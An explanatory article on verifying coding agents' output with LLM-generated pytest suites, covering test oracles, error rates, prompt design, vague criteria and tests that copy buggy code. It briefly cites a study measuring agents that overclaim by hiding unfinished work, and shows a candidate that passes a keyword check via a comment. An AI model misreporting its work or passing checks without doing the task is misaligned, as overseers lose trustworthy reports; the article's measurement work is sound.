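# Using LLM-generated pytest suites to verify the work of coding agents, and the risk of tests that only check for keywords

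## What the tests have to decide, and how their errors are counted

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out software tasks described in plain language. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands, and returns the changed code. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so their users want a second program to check whether the code is correct.

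A verifier is a program that takes one attempt at a task, called a candidate, and returns a verdict on it. A candidate might be a patch (a set of edits to existing files) or a whole changed repository. For Python projects, the verifier is often a suite of tests for pytest, a widely used testing tool. One way to create a verifier is to have a language model write a file of tests from acceptance criteria. Each criterion is a written statement of one observable condition that the finished work must meet, such as "a user with an expired password cannot log in". The file then runs against the agent's work, and the result stands without further input from the model.

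### A small function and five attempts at it

A function that fetches something over an unreliable network shows most of the difficulties in a few lines. `fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3)` receives another function, `call`, and has to meet four criteria:

1. After a `ConnectionError`, and after no other kind of error, it tries again.
2. It makes at most `attempts` calls, where `attempts` is 1 or more.
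3. It returns the first successful result.
4. If every call fails, it re-raises the last error.

`ConnectionError` is Python's built-in exception for a failed connection, and to re-raise an exception is to pass a caught one on to whoever called the function. Suppose five agents each hand in a version. The first two are correct:

```python
# Candidate A
def fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3):
    for n in range(attempts):
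        try:
            return call()
        except ConnectionError:
            if n == attempts - 1:
                raise

# Candidate B
def fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3):
    try:
        return call()
    except ConnectionError:
        if attempts <= 1:
            raise
    return fetch_with_retry(call, attempts - 1)
```

A uses a loop. B has no loop at all: after a failure it calls itself with one attempt fewer. The criteria leave that choice open, so if A serves as the reference solution (the implementation taken to be correct), B is a valid alternative to it. The other three are wrong:

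```python
# Candidate C
def fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3):
    for n in range(attempts + 1):
        try:
            return call()
        except ConnectionError:
            if n == attempts:
                raise

# Candidate D
def fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3):
    for _ in range(attempts):
        try:
            return call()
        except ConnectionError:
            pass
    return None

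# Candidate E
def fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3):
    # for n in range(attempts): try: return call()
    # except ConnectionError: retry, then raise
    return call()
```

C treats `attempts` as the number of retries after the first call, so it makes one call too many. D suppresses the last error and returns `None`, which the rest of the program may treat as an empty page. E calls once and never retries, but a search of the file for `except ConnectionError` will find a match in a comment.

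### How pytest reaches a verdict

A unit test runs one small piece of a program and compares the result with the expected one. pytest's *Anatomy of a test* divides a test into four steps: arrange the circumstances, act, assert something about the result, and clean up. Here is a test of `fetch_with_retry` against a server that never responds.

```python
import pytest
from fetcher import fetch_with_retry

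class DeadServer:
    def __init__(self):
        self.calls = 0

    def __call__(self):
        self.calls += 1
        raise ConnectionError

@pytest.fixture
def dead_server():
    return DeadServer()

def test_gives_up_after_three_calls(dead_server):
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        fetch_with_retry(dead_server, attempts=3)
    assert dead_server.calls == 3
```

pytest's *Get Started* explains that, by default, the tool looks for files named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py` and runs the functions in them whose names begin with `test_`. A plain Python `assert` states a condition, and the test fails if the condition is false. The `pytest.raises` block passes only if the code inside it raises the named error. The function marked `@pytest.fixture` sets up what a test needs. pytest's *About fixtures* describes a fixture as a way to give tests a defined and consistent context. A test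 uses a fixture by naming it as a parameter, and pytest builds it and passes it in. Some fixtures are built in, such as `tmp_path`, which provides a fresh temporary directory for each test.

A and B pass this test. C fails because it makes a fourth call, D because no error reaches the `raises` block, and E because it stops after one call. So a single test of about a dozen lines classifies all five candidates correctly. It would still wrongly pass a sixth candidate that also retries after a `ValueError`, because the test raises only one kind of error, so a real suite needs more tests.

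When a run ends, pytest returns a number called an exit code, which is usually what an automated verifier reads. Pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven: 0 means that all tests passed, 1 that some failed, and 5 that pytest collected no tests. The other four cover an interrupted run, an internal error, a mistake in the command, and too many warnings. A script that accepts everything except code 1 will accept any candidate when no test has run. A script that rejects on every code except 0 is safer, but it also rejects candidates for the verifier's own faults. For example, if the suite's author names the file `retry_checks.py`, a bare `pytest` command won't collect it and will exit with code 5, so the script will reject all five candidates.

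Skipped tests are a less obvious way for a suite to pass without checking the code. A test can carry a mark that tells pytest not to run it, for instance on the wrong operating system, and pytest's *How to use skip and xfail* presents this as a way of "keeping the test suite green". If a suite has ten test functions and all of them carry a skip mark, pytest ends with exit code 0. The related mark `xfail` labels a test that its author expects to fail, and by default the suite stays green whether that test fails or unexpectedly passes. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of machine-written verifiers, had to drop 35 tasks because the checking code that came with them counted skipped tests as passes.

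### What hangs on the verdict

Such verdicts have four main uses. One is scoring a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software problems taken from real projects, counts a problem as resolved if the candidate patch passes two groups of tests: those that failed before the repair and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. The public compares models by the percentage of problems they resolve.

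Another use is choosing among patches. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had a model attempt each of those 500 problems 16 times. With Qwen3-32B, picking an attempt at random resolved 22.6% of the problems, while a perfect picker would have resolved 51.4%. A good verifier could close much of that gap without changing the model that writes the patches. A yes or no is a coarse signal for this purpose, so people often rank the patches by pass ratio, the fraction of a suite's checks that each one passes. Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Verifiers*, tested this kind of ranking with ten model-written tests per problem.

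In training, the verdict becomes a reward. A model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, explains that passing a wrong solution reinforces the wrong behaviour, while failing a correct one penalises the right behaviour.

The last use is the ordinary one of accepting work in a project. The agent proposes a change, the tests run, and the change is merged or sent back. There is often only one candidate, so a mistake can't be averaged out across many, and if the suite passes candidate D, D becomes part of the project.

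### What determinism buys

A pytest verdict is deterministic when the same candidate in the same environment gets the same verdict every time. People can then rerun a disputed result, or compare two agents without worrying that chance in the judging favored one of them. No model takes part in the judging, so each further verdict uses some processor time but adds no model fees. Anyone can also inspect the grounds for a verdict and dispute them. The line `assert dead_server.calls == 3`, for example, shows why C failed.

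A test that reads the clock, calls a live server or draws random numbers without a fixed seed can give a different result from one run to the next. Tests are also easy to run only after the project itself can run, and Raghavendra and colleagues give the overhead of setting up an environment for each task as a reason to look for methods that run no code.

The usual method of that kind is to have a language model read the candidate and judge it directly, but its verdicts can vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, had flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% over repeated trials at temperature 1, where sampling is random. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The remaining flips probably came from floating-point and batching effects on the provider's servers, which a user can't switch off. Stronger judges are more consistent. In *Quantifying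 Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified each of 774 agent runs eight times by whether the agent had admitted to leaving work unfinished. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Judging whether code is correct is a different task, but the result suggests that tests' advantage in repeatability is shrinking.

Consistent error is the more serious problem with judges. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models read a requirement and an implementation and judged, without running the code, whether the implementation met the requirement. They often rejected correct code, and prompts that also asked for an explanation and a fix could make this substantially worse.

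Determinism doesn't prevent consistent errors in tests either. Suppose the model that wrote the test above had misread `attempts` the way candidate C's author did, and had put `== 4` in the last line. The suite would then reject A and B and accept C every time, on every machine, so running it a hundred times and taking a vote wouldn't change the result.

### Someone has to know the right answer

Testers call the part of a test that tells right results from wrong ones the test oracle, and the difficulty of getting a reliable one is the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Suppose the function returns false for 1900. Choosing 1900 as an input is relatively easy, but judging the result requires an oracle that already includes the fact that 1900 was not a leap year, because years divisible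 by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

Language models seem to have trouble with the same part, the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) reports a manual classification of faulty tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote from the descriptions in seven collections of programming problems. In every collection, roughly four-fifths or more of the faults were in the expected output, and the rest were in the input. A larger model will make fewer mistakes, and its split might be different.

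A finished assertion doesn't show where its number came from. The 3 in `assert dead_server.calls == 3` might come from criterion 2, from the behaviour of existing code, or from a guess about how retry functions usually work. Mughal and Bilal therefore propose asking what justifies an oracle's verdict. They reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models, and in just over half, the oracle's verdict wasn't based on a specification. They note that an oracle taken from existing code accepts whatever the code does now, so it can catch later changes but not a bug that is already there. A test writer who ran candidate C, counted four calls and wrote down `4` would produce the wrong test described above.

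Knowing the right answer for one input still isn't enough to tell whether the program is right. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner gives two examples from the tester Doug Hoffman. A program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 and get 4 matches the expected output but is plainly broken. A test that expects a network printer to deliver a page within a minute will fail a printer that is properly finishing someone else's long document first. Kaner observes that an automated test would make both mistakes, though a person at the keyboard would probably avoid them. *The Verification Horizon* makes the more general point that any verifier is a stand-in for what people wanted, and that unit tests cover only a small part of that intent.

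### Counting the two errors

Kaner's two examples illustrate the two ways a verdict can be wrong. A false acceptance passes a wrong candidate, and a false rejection fails a correct one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the subject by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines two matching properties by comparing a test oracle with a hypothetical one that is always right. A test oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. According to the survey, no oracle can in general be both, so the practical thing to measure is how far a suite falls short of each.

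Two rates do this, and both need a set of candidates whose correctness someone has already established. The true positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of correct candidates that the verifier accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the percentage of wrong candidates that it rejects. "Positive" here means a correct candidate; people who hunt bugs sometimes use the word for an alarm, which turns the labels round. Yin and colleagues combine the two rates into one figure, normalized balanced accuracy:

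normalized balanced accuracy = TPR + TNR − 100

A perfect verifier scores 100 + 100 − 100 = 100. One that accepts everything scores 0, because its TPR is 100 and its TNR is 0, and so does one that rejects everything, with a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 100. A verifier that accepts candidates at random, each with probability *p* per cent, has an expected score of 0, because its expected TPR is *p* and its expected TNR is 100 − *p*. The table gives the scores of five verifiers of `fetch_with_retry` alongside their plain accuracy, the percentage of all verdicts that are right.

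| What the verifier does | Accepts | TPR | TNR | Normalized balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects three calls, then the error | A, B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expects the error, ignores the number of calls | A, B, C, E | 100 | 33 | 33 | 60 |
| Accepts everything | A, B, C, D, E | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Rejects everything | none | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Expects four calls, then the error | C | 0 | 67 | −33 | 40 |

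The second and fourth rows show why the balanced figure is preferable. By plain accuracy, a test that catches candidate D is no better than a verifier that rejects everything, because three of the five candidates happen to be wrong and rejecting them all is right 60% of the time. The last row shows that a score can fall below zero when a verifier is more likely to accept wrong work than correct work.

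The score depends on which wrong candidates are in the set. If D were the only one, the test that ignores the number of calls would score 100, and nobody would learn that it accepts C and E. A high TNR on careless mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a test catches subtle ones.

The score also doesn't account for how often the agent's work is correct. A suite with a TPR of 90 and a TNR of 90 scores a respectable 80. If a weak agent submits 100 candidates and 10 are correct, the suite accepts 9 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the candidates it accepts are wrong. If a strong agent gets 90 right, the same suite accepts 81 correct candidates and only 1 wrong one. Its more common mistake is then rejecting correct work, which it does nine times.

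## From acceptance criteria to a pytest file

Turning acceptance criteria into tests requires choosing inputs and working out what a correct program would do with each of them. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model for both steps and published their prompts in full. They used the generated tests to measure how much of each task a coding agent completed with and without a "skill", a package of written instructions for a particular kind of work. On average, skills made almost no difference.

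### One document for the agent and the test writer

The benchmark covers 98 skills, with ten tasks for each. Han and colleagues matched every skill with an open-source project and froze the project at one version, so that later changes to it couldn't affect the results. A language model then wrote a requirement document for each task, with four fields:

- Background gives the context that a newcomer to the project would need.
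- Requirement states the objective.
- File Operations lists the files to create or change.
- Acceptance Criteria sets out the conditions that count as done.

The prompt for this step requires a document that someone could work from without any other knowledge. The model has to give exact file paths, name the important edge cases and failures, and word each criterion as an observable outcome. It also has to keep the skill's own methods out of the document and avoid phrases such as "recommended to use", since otherwise the agent working without the skill would get the skill's advice.

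The appendix prints one of these documents, for a task in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The agent has to complete the support for 16-, 32- and 64-bit unsigned integers (whole numbers that can't be negative) in several operations, including addition and comparison. The document names four C++ files to modify and ends with five acceptance criteria. Under one of them, when all the inputs share an unsigned type, the result keeps that type unless PyTorch's existing rules require otherwise. This criterion translates almost directly into a test that adds two arrays of 32-bit unsigned integers and checks the sums and the type of the result.

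Another criterion is that edge cases such as the largest representable value and "boundary shift counts" "behave consistently and do not crash". This is harder to use because it doesn't give the expected values, so the test writer has to find them elsewhere or test only for crashes. The document also advises contributors to prefer small additions over rewriting the core routines. A test that only runs the operations can't check that, and the advice looks like the kind of guidance that the prompt forbids.

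### The "professional test engineer" prompt

The coding agent receives the finished document as its task. A model also receives the document inside a second fixed prompt, which gives the model the role of a "professional test engineer". This prompt also has fields for the project's location and language, the available tools and the time limit for each test, but no field for a finished solution.

Han and colleagues describe the model's work as three steps: listing the testable behaviours in each criterion, choosing representative and edge cases for them, and encoding the cases in a deterministic pytest file. The prompt itself opens with general principles and doesn't number these steps. Under those principles, the tests must separate finished work from work that merely looks plausible, run the code and check its actual output, cover every criterion, and check that values are correct rather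 than just present.

The prompt then lists prohibited patterns. The model may not write tests that only search the source code for a keyword or only check that a file exists. It also may not write very lenient assertions, such as `assert len(results) >= 1`, or any assertion that a trivially wrong output could pass. If the agent produces a configuration or data file, the test must parse the file and check its structure and meaning. The prompt also requires at least ten tests per task, each with a docstring (a line of text inside the function that explains what it verifies), and no output other than executable code.

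Each task has its own Docker container, a packaged environment that holds the project and the software it depends on. The tests run there once the agent has finished, and the agent's score is its pass ratio. One task was to add four workflow files under `ci/`. An agent put them under `.github/workflows/ci/` instead, even though the requirement named the directory. The tests didn't find the files, and 14 of the 16 checks failed, for a pass ratio of 12.5%. The ratio alone doesn't show that the main mistake was the location.

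Han and colleagues do not report checking the generated tests against a reference solution, and they leave human review to future work, so the true positive and true negative rates of these verifiers are unknown. They acknowledge that their tests may miss intended behaviours or favour particular implementations. A team can check its tests more thoroughly. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the tests for each of their 100 tasks on a reference solution, an equivalent program and a deliberately wrong one.

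Without such a check, model-written tests can be wrong very often. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 35% to 51% of the tests written by Gemma 3.3, a small open model, were valid on a set of programming problems that call many different libraries. Stronger models should do better, but how much better they would do on the tasks of *SWE-Skills-Bench* is unknown.

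### The same steps by hand

The three steps also work for `fetch_with_retry`. Its first criterion contains two claims, that the function retries after a `ConnectionError` and that it doesn't retry after any other error, so the criterion gets two rows.

| Criterion | Behaviour | Input | Expected result | Test name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries again after a `ConnectionError` | One `ConnectionError`, then `"page"` | Two calls | `test_retries_after_connection_error` |
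| 1 | Stops after any other error | A `ValueError` or a `TimeoutError`, then `"page"` | One call, then that error | `test_stops_after_other_errors` |
| 2 | Stays within the limit | Only `ConnectionError`s, with `attempts` at 1 and at 3 | At most 1 call and at most 3 | `test_stays_within_the_limit` |
| 3 | Returns the first success | Two `ConnectionError`s, then `"first"`, then `"second"` | `"first"` | `test_returns_the_first_success` |
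| 4 | Re-raises the last error | Only `ConnectionError`s | The last error that `call` raised | `test_reraises_the_last_error` |

The input column takes the most thought. It includes `TimeoutError` because both `TimeoutError` and `ConnectionError` are subclasses of `OSError`, so a candidate that retries after every `OSError` would pass a test that used only `ValueError`. An `attempts` value of 1 is the smallest that criterion 2 allows. In the row for criterion 3, the first success comes on the third of three allowed calls, so a candidate that gives up one call early will fail.

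Criterion 2 excludes an `attempts` value of 0, which seems like another obvious edge case. Given 0, candidate A returns `None` without calling anything, while candidate B makes one call. Both are correct because the criteria don't specify what should happen, so any test that required a particular behaviour would reject at least one correct candidate.

Every row in the table includes an error, which suits a function meant to handle errors. A model might not produce such a table unprompted. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (2026), a study of machine-written acceptance criteria, cites earlier work in which GPT models consistently wrote too few scenarios about failures, so its own prompt requires a negative or edge-case scenario.

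Choosing a test's inputs before its expected results also helps. Taherkhani and colleagues have a model first write test stubs, each with a scenario and an input but no expected value. The model then completes each stub several times, and the most common completion becomes the test. They argue that a model asked for inputs and expected results together may choose simple inputs whose answers are easy to get right. Their method raised the proportion of valid tests by 7% to 19%. Using the most common completion should remove random errors in arithmetic or logic, but not a misreading repeated across most completions.

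In code, the table becomes this file:

```python
# test_fetcher.py
from contextlib import suppress

import pytest
from fetcher import fetch_with_retry

class FakeCall:
    """Stands in for `call` and works through a list of outcomes."""

    def __init__(self, *outcomes):
        self.outcomes = outcomes
        self.used = []

    def __call__(self):
        outcome = self.outcomes[len(self.used)]
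        self.used.append(outcome)
        if isinstance(outcome, Exception):
            raise outcome
        return outcome

def always_down():
    return FakeCall(*[ConnectionError() for _ in range(10)])

def test_retries_after_connection_error():
    """Criterion 1: a ConnectionError leads to another call."""
    call = FakeCall(ConnectionError(), "page")
    fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3)
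    assert len(call.used) == 2

@pytest.mark.parametrize("error", [ValueError, TimeoutError])
def test_stops_after_other_errors(error):
    """Criterion 1: no other kind of error leads to another call."""
    call = FakeCall(error(), "page")
    with pytest.raises(error):
        fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3)
    assert len(call.used) == 1

@pytest.mark.parametrize("attempts", [1, 3])
def test_stays_within_the_limit(attempts):
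    """Criterion 2: there are at most `attempts` calls."""
    call = always_down()
    with suppress(ConnectionError):
        fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=attempts)
    assert len(call.used) <= attempts

def test_returns_the_first_success():
    """Criterion 3: a success on the last allowed call still counts."""
    call = FakeCall(ConnectionError(), ConnectionError(), "first", "second")
    assert fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3) == "first"

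def test_reraises_the_last_error():
    """Criterion 4: if every call fails, the last error comes out."""
    call = always_down()
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError) as caught:
        fetch_with_retry(call, attempts=3)
    assert caught.value is call.used[-1]
```

`FakeCall` replaces the network. It raises or returns the listed outcomes in order and records them in `used`, so the length of `used` is the number of calls. The `parametrize` mark runs a test once for each value in its list, and pytest counts each run separately, which makes seven checks in all. `suppress(ConnectionError)` ignores that error in the test of the limit, because criterion 4 covers whether the error reaches the caller.

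Here is how the five candidates do:

| Candidate | Checks passed | Failed tests | Exit code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 7 | none | 0 | accept |
| B | 7 of 7 | none | 0 | accept |
| C | 5 of 7 | limit, with both values | 1 | reject |
| D | 6 of 7 | last error | 1 | reject |
| E | 5 of 7 | retry; first success | 1 | reject |

The suite accepts both correct candidates and rejects all three wrong ones, so its normalized balanced accuracy is 100. A candidate must pass every check to be accepted. If candidates were scored by pass ratio instead, D would look quite good at 86%, despite the lost error.

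The failed tests also match the criteria that were broken. C breaks only the limit, and it fails only the test of the limit because the last test compares the error that comes out with the last one that `call` raised. If the last test had used the third error in the list instead, C would have failed that test too, and someone reading the results would have looked for two faults instead of one.

The suite still has no test that calls the function without a value for `attempts`, so a candidate whose default was 5 would pass, even though the task's signature sets it to 3. None of the four criteria covers the default, so a test writer who works through them one at a time can easily overlook it. The suite's seven checks are also fewer than the ten that Han and colleagues require, though their tasks are much larger than one function.

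### Given, When, Then

Many teams write acceptance criteria in a fixed form that already separates the input from the expected result. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) describes the form: "Given" defines the context, "When" describes an event or action, and "Then" asserts the expected outcome. The language built on these keywords is Gherkin, and a single example written in it is a scenario. The first row of the table would look like this:

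```gherkin
Scenario: The connection fails once
  Given a call that raises a ConnectionError and then returns "page"
  When I run fetch_with_retry with 3 attempts
  Then the call has run twice
```

The three lines correspond to the arrange, act and assert steps of a pytest test. Tools such as Cucumber can run a scenario directly once a programmer has written a step definition (a piece of code) for each line. A language model can also write the pytest test from the scenario.

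Jagielski, Rojas and Abel (2025), in *Exploratory Study on Private GPTs for LLM-Driven Test Generation*, compared this form with free prose on two programs, one that prints "hello world" and one that recognises handwritten digits. They used one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, on a private server, gave it the program's code and ran each prompt about 100 times. The table gives the share of generated test files with at least one test that ran, and the share with at least one that passed.

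| Program | Measure | Free prose | Given/When/Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello World | A test ran | 71.0% | 97.8% |
| Hello World | A test passed | 15.0% | 96.7% |
| Digit recognition | A test ran | 49.4% | 94.6% |
| Digit recognition | A test passed | 9.1% | 6.8% |

The format probably doesn't explain all of the jump from 15.0% to 96.7%. The free-prose criterion was that the program "should return hello world", but the program prints the text and returns nothing. The structured version named the main function and the standard output, which is where printed text goes, so the model got a more accurate requirement as well as a tidier one. The 96.7% was also measured after Jagielski and colleagues had repaired missing imports. They found the errors in the free-prose tests, such as calls to functions that don't exist, much harder to repair.

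On digit recognition, the structured prompt again produced far more files that ran, but slightly fewer that passed. That prompt included extra instructions, such as not to refer to non-existent resources, so this comparison also changes several things at once. The criterion required accuracy above 95% on "a test set" without identifying one, and some of the generated tests made up their own data or used the training data. Given/When/Then has a place for the setup, but someone still has to describe it fully.

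Neither experiment included a wrong program, so these figures don't measure how often the tests would accept one. The study used one model and two small programs, so it supports only the conclusion that precise, structured criteria helped this model write tests that run. Jagielski and colleagues also had the model translate free prose into Gherkin. The resulting tests were better than those from prose alone and worse than those from hand-written Gherkin. In the digit example, the model invented a requirement about random string data, so a person should read the translation before it is used to write tests.

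A much larger study did measure whether the tests catch faults. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, collected 5,086 Gherkin scenarios from eight open-source projects, each paired with the developers' own test. For 2,051 of these, they gave agents the scenario and the declarations of the relevant functions, but not their implementations. They then ran each generated test on the real program and on mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate fault. They counted a test as adequate if it passed on the real program and caught every mutant that the developers' test caught. The Codex agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced the most passing tests. It had a passing test for 82.8% of the scenarios, but only 33.8% of its tests were adequate.

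Qi and colleagues examined 200 tests that passed but missed mutants. The scenarios already had the recommended form, but in 90% to 99% of the cases for each configuration, the researchers traced the shortfall to something the scenario left unstated, often the setup. For example, in a library for Word documents, a "Given" line might name a document in a certain state without mentioning that the developers' test opens one of the project's sample files. Generated tests that also opened a sample file were adequate 81.8% of the time, compared with 24.6% for tests that constructed the state themselves.

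In other cases the scenario left out part of the expected outcome. In one project, the "Then" lines mentioned a few fields of a server's response, while the developers' tests compared the whole response. When one of the researchers added the full comparison to the scenarios, the number of adequate tests rose from 2 to 14 out of 17. The researcher knew what the developers' tests checked, so the experiment shows how much complete wording helps but gives little evidence of how easily a requirement's author would think of it unprompted. A single developer's test is also a demanding standard, since a generated test that misses some of the mutants it catches may still be valid on a narrower reading of the scenario.

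### When a criterion is too vague to test

Suppose the retry function had a fifth criterion, "It waits sensibly between attempts." *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents ask for clarification, distinguishes between instructions that are unclear because of a missing goal, missing premises or ambiguous terms. This criterion has at least two of these problems. "Sensibly" is ambiguous, since it could mean a tenth of a second or a minute, and a premise is missing, because the function's signature includes nothing a test could use to observe the wait.

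One remedy is to rewrite the criterion around an interface, meaning an agreed point where outside code can reach the function. For example: "Between attempts it calls `sleep(seconds)`, a function that it receives as a parameter, with 1 after the first failure and double the previous value after each later one." The test can then pass in a function that records the waits, and nobody has to sit through them:

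```python
def test_doubles_the_wait_after_each_failure():
    """Criterion 5: the waits between four calls are 1, 2 and 4 seconds."""
    waits = []
    with suppress(ConnectionError):
        fetch_with_retry(always_down(), attempts=4, sleep=waits.append)
    assert waits == [1, 2, 4]
```

Candidates A and B both fail this test because neither accepts a `sleep` parameter. Coding agents therefore need to know the interface before they start. The task descriptions in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of long software tasks, name the classes and functions that the tests expect, where relevant. Li and colleagues specify how to invoke the software, what inputs it accepts and what outputs it produces, but leave the internal design to the agent.

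The original criterion doesn't specify waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds, so a test writer who chose them without asking whoever wrote the criterion would be making up a requirement. *SWE-Clar* gives some idea of how much asking helps. Its tasks come from real freelance jobs, each with at least $4,000 in payments, and begin with incomplete requests. A language model plays a client who knows the full requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every acceptance test on 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%.

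A test writer with an incomplete requirement lacks the same information as these agents, even though the agents were building software. A real client may not have an answer ready, however, and getting an answer doesn't guarantee understanding. When the researchers quizzed nine models on requirements that the client had fully disclosed, each model got between 2.8% and 6.4% of them wrong. It is safer to send the rewritten criterion back to its author for approval before turning it into a test.

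If the author can't be reached or can't decide, the remaining option is to keep the criterion and mark it as unchecked. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) similarly forbids the model that writes its tasks from dropping an obligation just because a reliable automatic check may be unavailable, and lets the model that later writes the tests mark it "unsupported". In pytest, a skipped test is a poor way to mark the criterion, because a skip leaves the exit code at 0. It is better to add a separate line next to the verdict, such as "criteria 1 to 4 passed, criterion 5 unchecked", so that a person knows to read the code that does the waiting.

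*LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) applies the same discipline to vehicle cybersecurity requirements. The model turns words like "strong" and "instantly" into rules only if it can tie them to a measurable condition, and it records everything else in a separate list of issues. Out of 222 items, it reported 75 issues. One was a password policy whose own example broke the policy, which had gone unnoticed for more than a year.

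## What the test writer should be allowed to see

The test file for `fetch_with_retry` begins by importing the function, but none of the four criteria included that import line. The test writer needs to know the module name, the function name and its parameters. The easiest way to give a model this information is to let it read the whole project, which often already contains the coding agent's finished work.

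*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, notes that source code can help the test writer resolve imports and construct objects, but can also supply the expected outputs. If the expected outputs come from the code, the suite compares the code with itself. The table lists the four main options for what the test writer sees, and each row adds to the row above.

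| What the writer sees | What it adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement alone | Expected results that don't depend on the code | Calls to functions that don't exist |
| Interface signatures | Real names, parameters and defaults | Calls that fit the signature but break an unwritten rule |
| The repository, with the target code removed | Fixtures, helpers and examples of correct use | Improvised setup where the project has its own |
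| The finished implementation | Tests that the writer can run and repair | Expected results copied from the code, including its bugs |

The signature of `fetch_with_retry` would give the test writer the default that the earlier suite left untested. The finished code would also show how many calls the function makes, and candidate C makes the wrong number.

### Tests that copy the implementation

The worry about the last row dates from 2024, when Mathews and Nagappan published *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*. They gave three test generators 287 faulty Python programs written by students on an introductory course, then ran each generated suite on the faulty program and on a correct solution to the same exercise.

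GitHub Copilot wrote its tests without running them. About 68% of its suites failed the faulty program and passed the correct one, as a good suite should, and only 4% did the reverse. The other two tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp, run their tests on the existing code and discard or rewrite those that fail. Of the suites they kept, 60% of CoverAgent's and 68% of CoverUp's passed the faulty program and failed the correct one.

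The filter is the main reason for the difference. A test that exposes a bug fails on the buggy code, so a tool that keeps only passing tests discards it. In SymPy, a mathematics library, the Morse code for the digit 1 was wrong for more than three years. When Mathews and Nagappan ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on the faulty version, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

Copying can also happen without a filter. Mathews and Nagappan showed Copilot a function, `find_sum`, that returned `a + b + 1`, and it wrote a test that expected 1 and 2 to give 4. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) has a similar example with a Java function that compares two values. A model wrote a test asserting that the result is true when it was given the correct version, and false when it was given a faulty one.

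In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted small faults into 145 past pull requests (proposed changes) from three large Python projects: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The projects' own tests didn't catch these faults. A model then wrote tests from the old code and the faulty new code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the model's tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

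After several later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the harmful tests still passed only on the faulty code. A developer who repairs such a fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the repair is wrong.

In these experiments, the code itself was the main description of what it should do. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) that adding a plain-language description improved the accuracy of generated tests by 18% and their detection of bugs by 34%. A team with good acceptance criteria might therefore hope that a model would follow them wherever they conflict with the code.

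### SpecGuardBench

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that hope on 291 tasks. Each gives a coding agent a single requirement, the repository and a reference implementation. The agent doesn't know whether the reference is correct, and is told to follow the requirement rather than the code. It has to write an input generator and a set of checks that can judge the program on any valid input, including inputs the agent didn't generate.

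The tasks come from 30 features of 13 open-source Python projects. Claude Opus 5 split each feature's specification into requirements that a program could break one at a time, copying their wording from the specification. About half of the requirements concern the value a function returns. Others concern the errors it raises, the data it must leave unchanged, or the functions it must call.

For each requirement, the model then made a violating implementation, a copy of the correct code with a fault that breaks that requirement. Zhong and colleagues kept the copy only if it met three conditions:

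- It passed the feature's original tests, so the fault was one that the existing suite missed.
- It behaved differently from the correct code on inputs that the model had chosen to expose the fault.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, confirmed by majority vote over three samples that the fault broke this requirement and no other.

One requirement, from the astronomy library astropy, is that a function that validates a setting must raise a `TypeError` unless the value is `None`, a string or a `Cosmology` object. The violating implementation also accepts numbers, and the original tests miss this because none of them passes in a number. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the agents under test, wrote a good check for this task. The check requires a `TypeError` for every value outside the three permitted kinds and asserts nothing about the permitted ones, because the requirement doesn't cover them.

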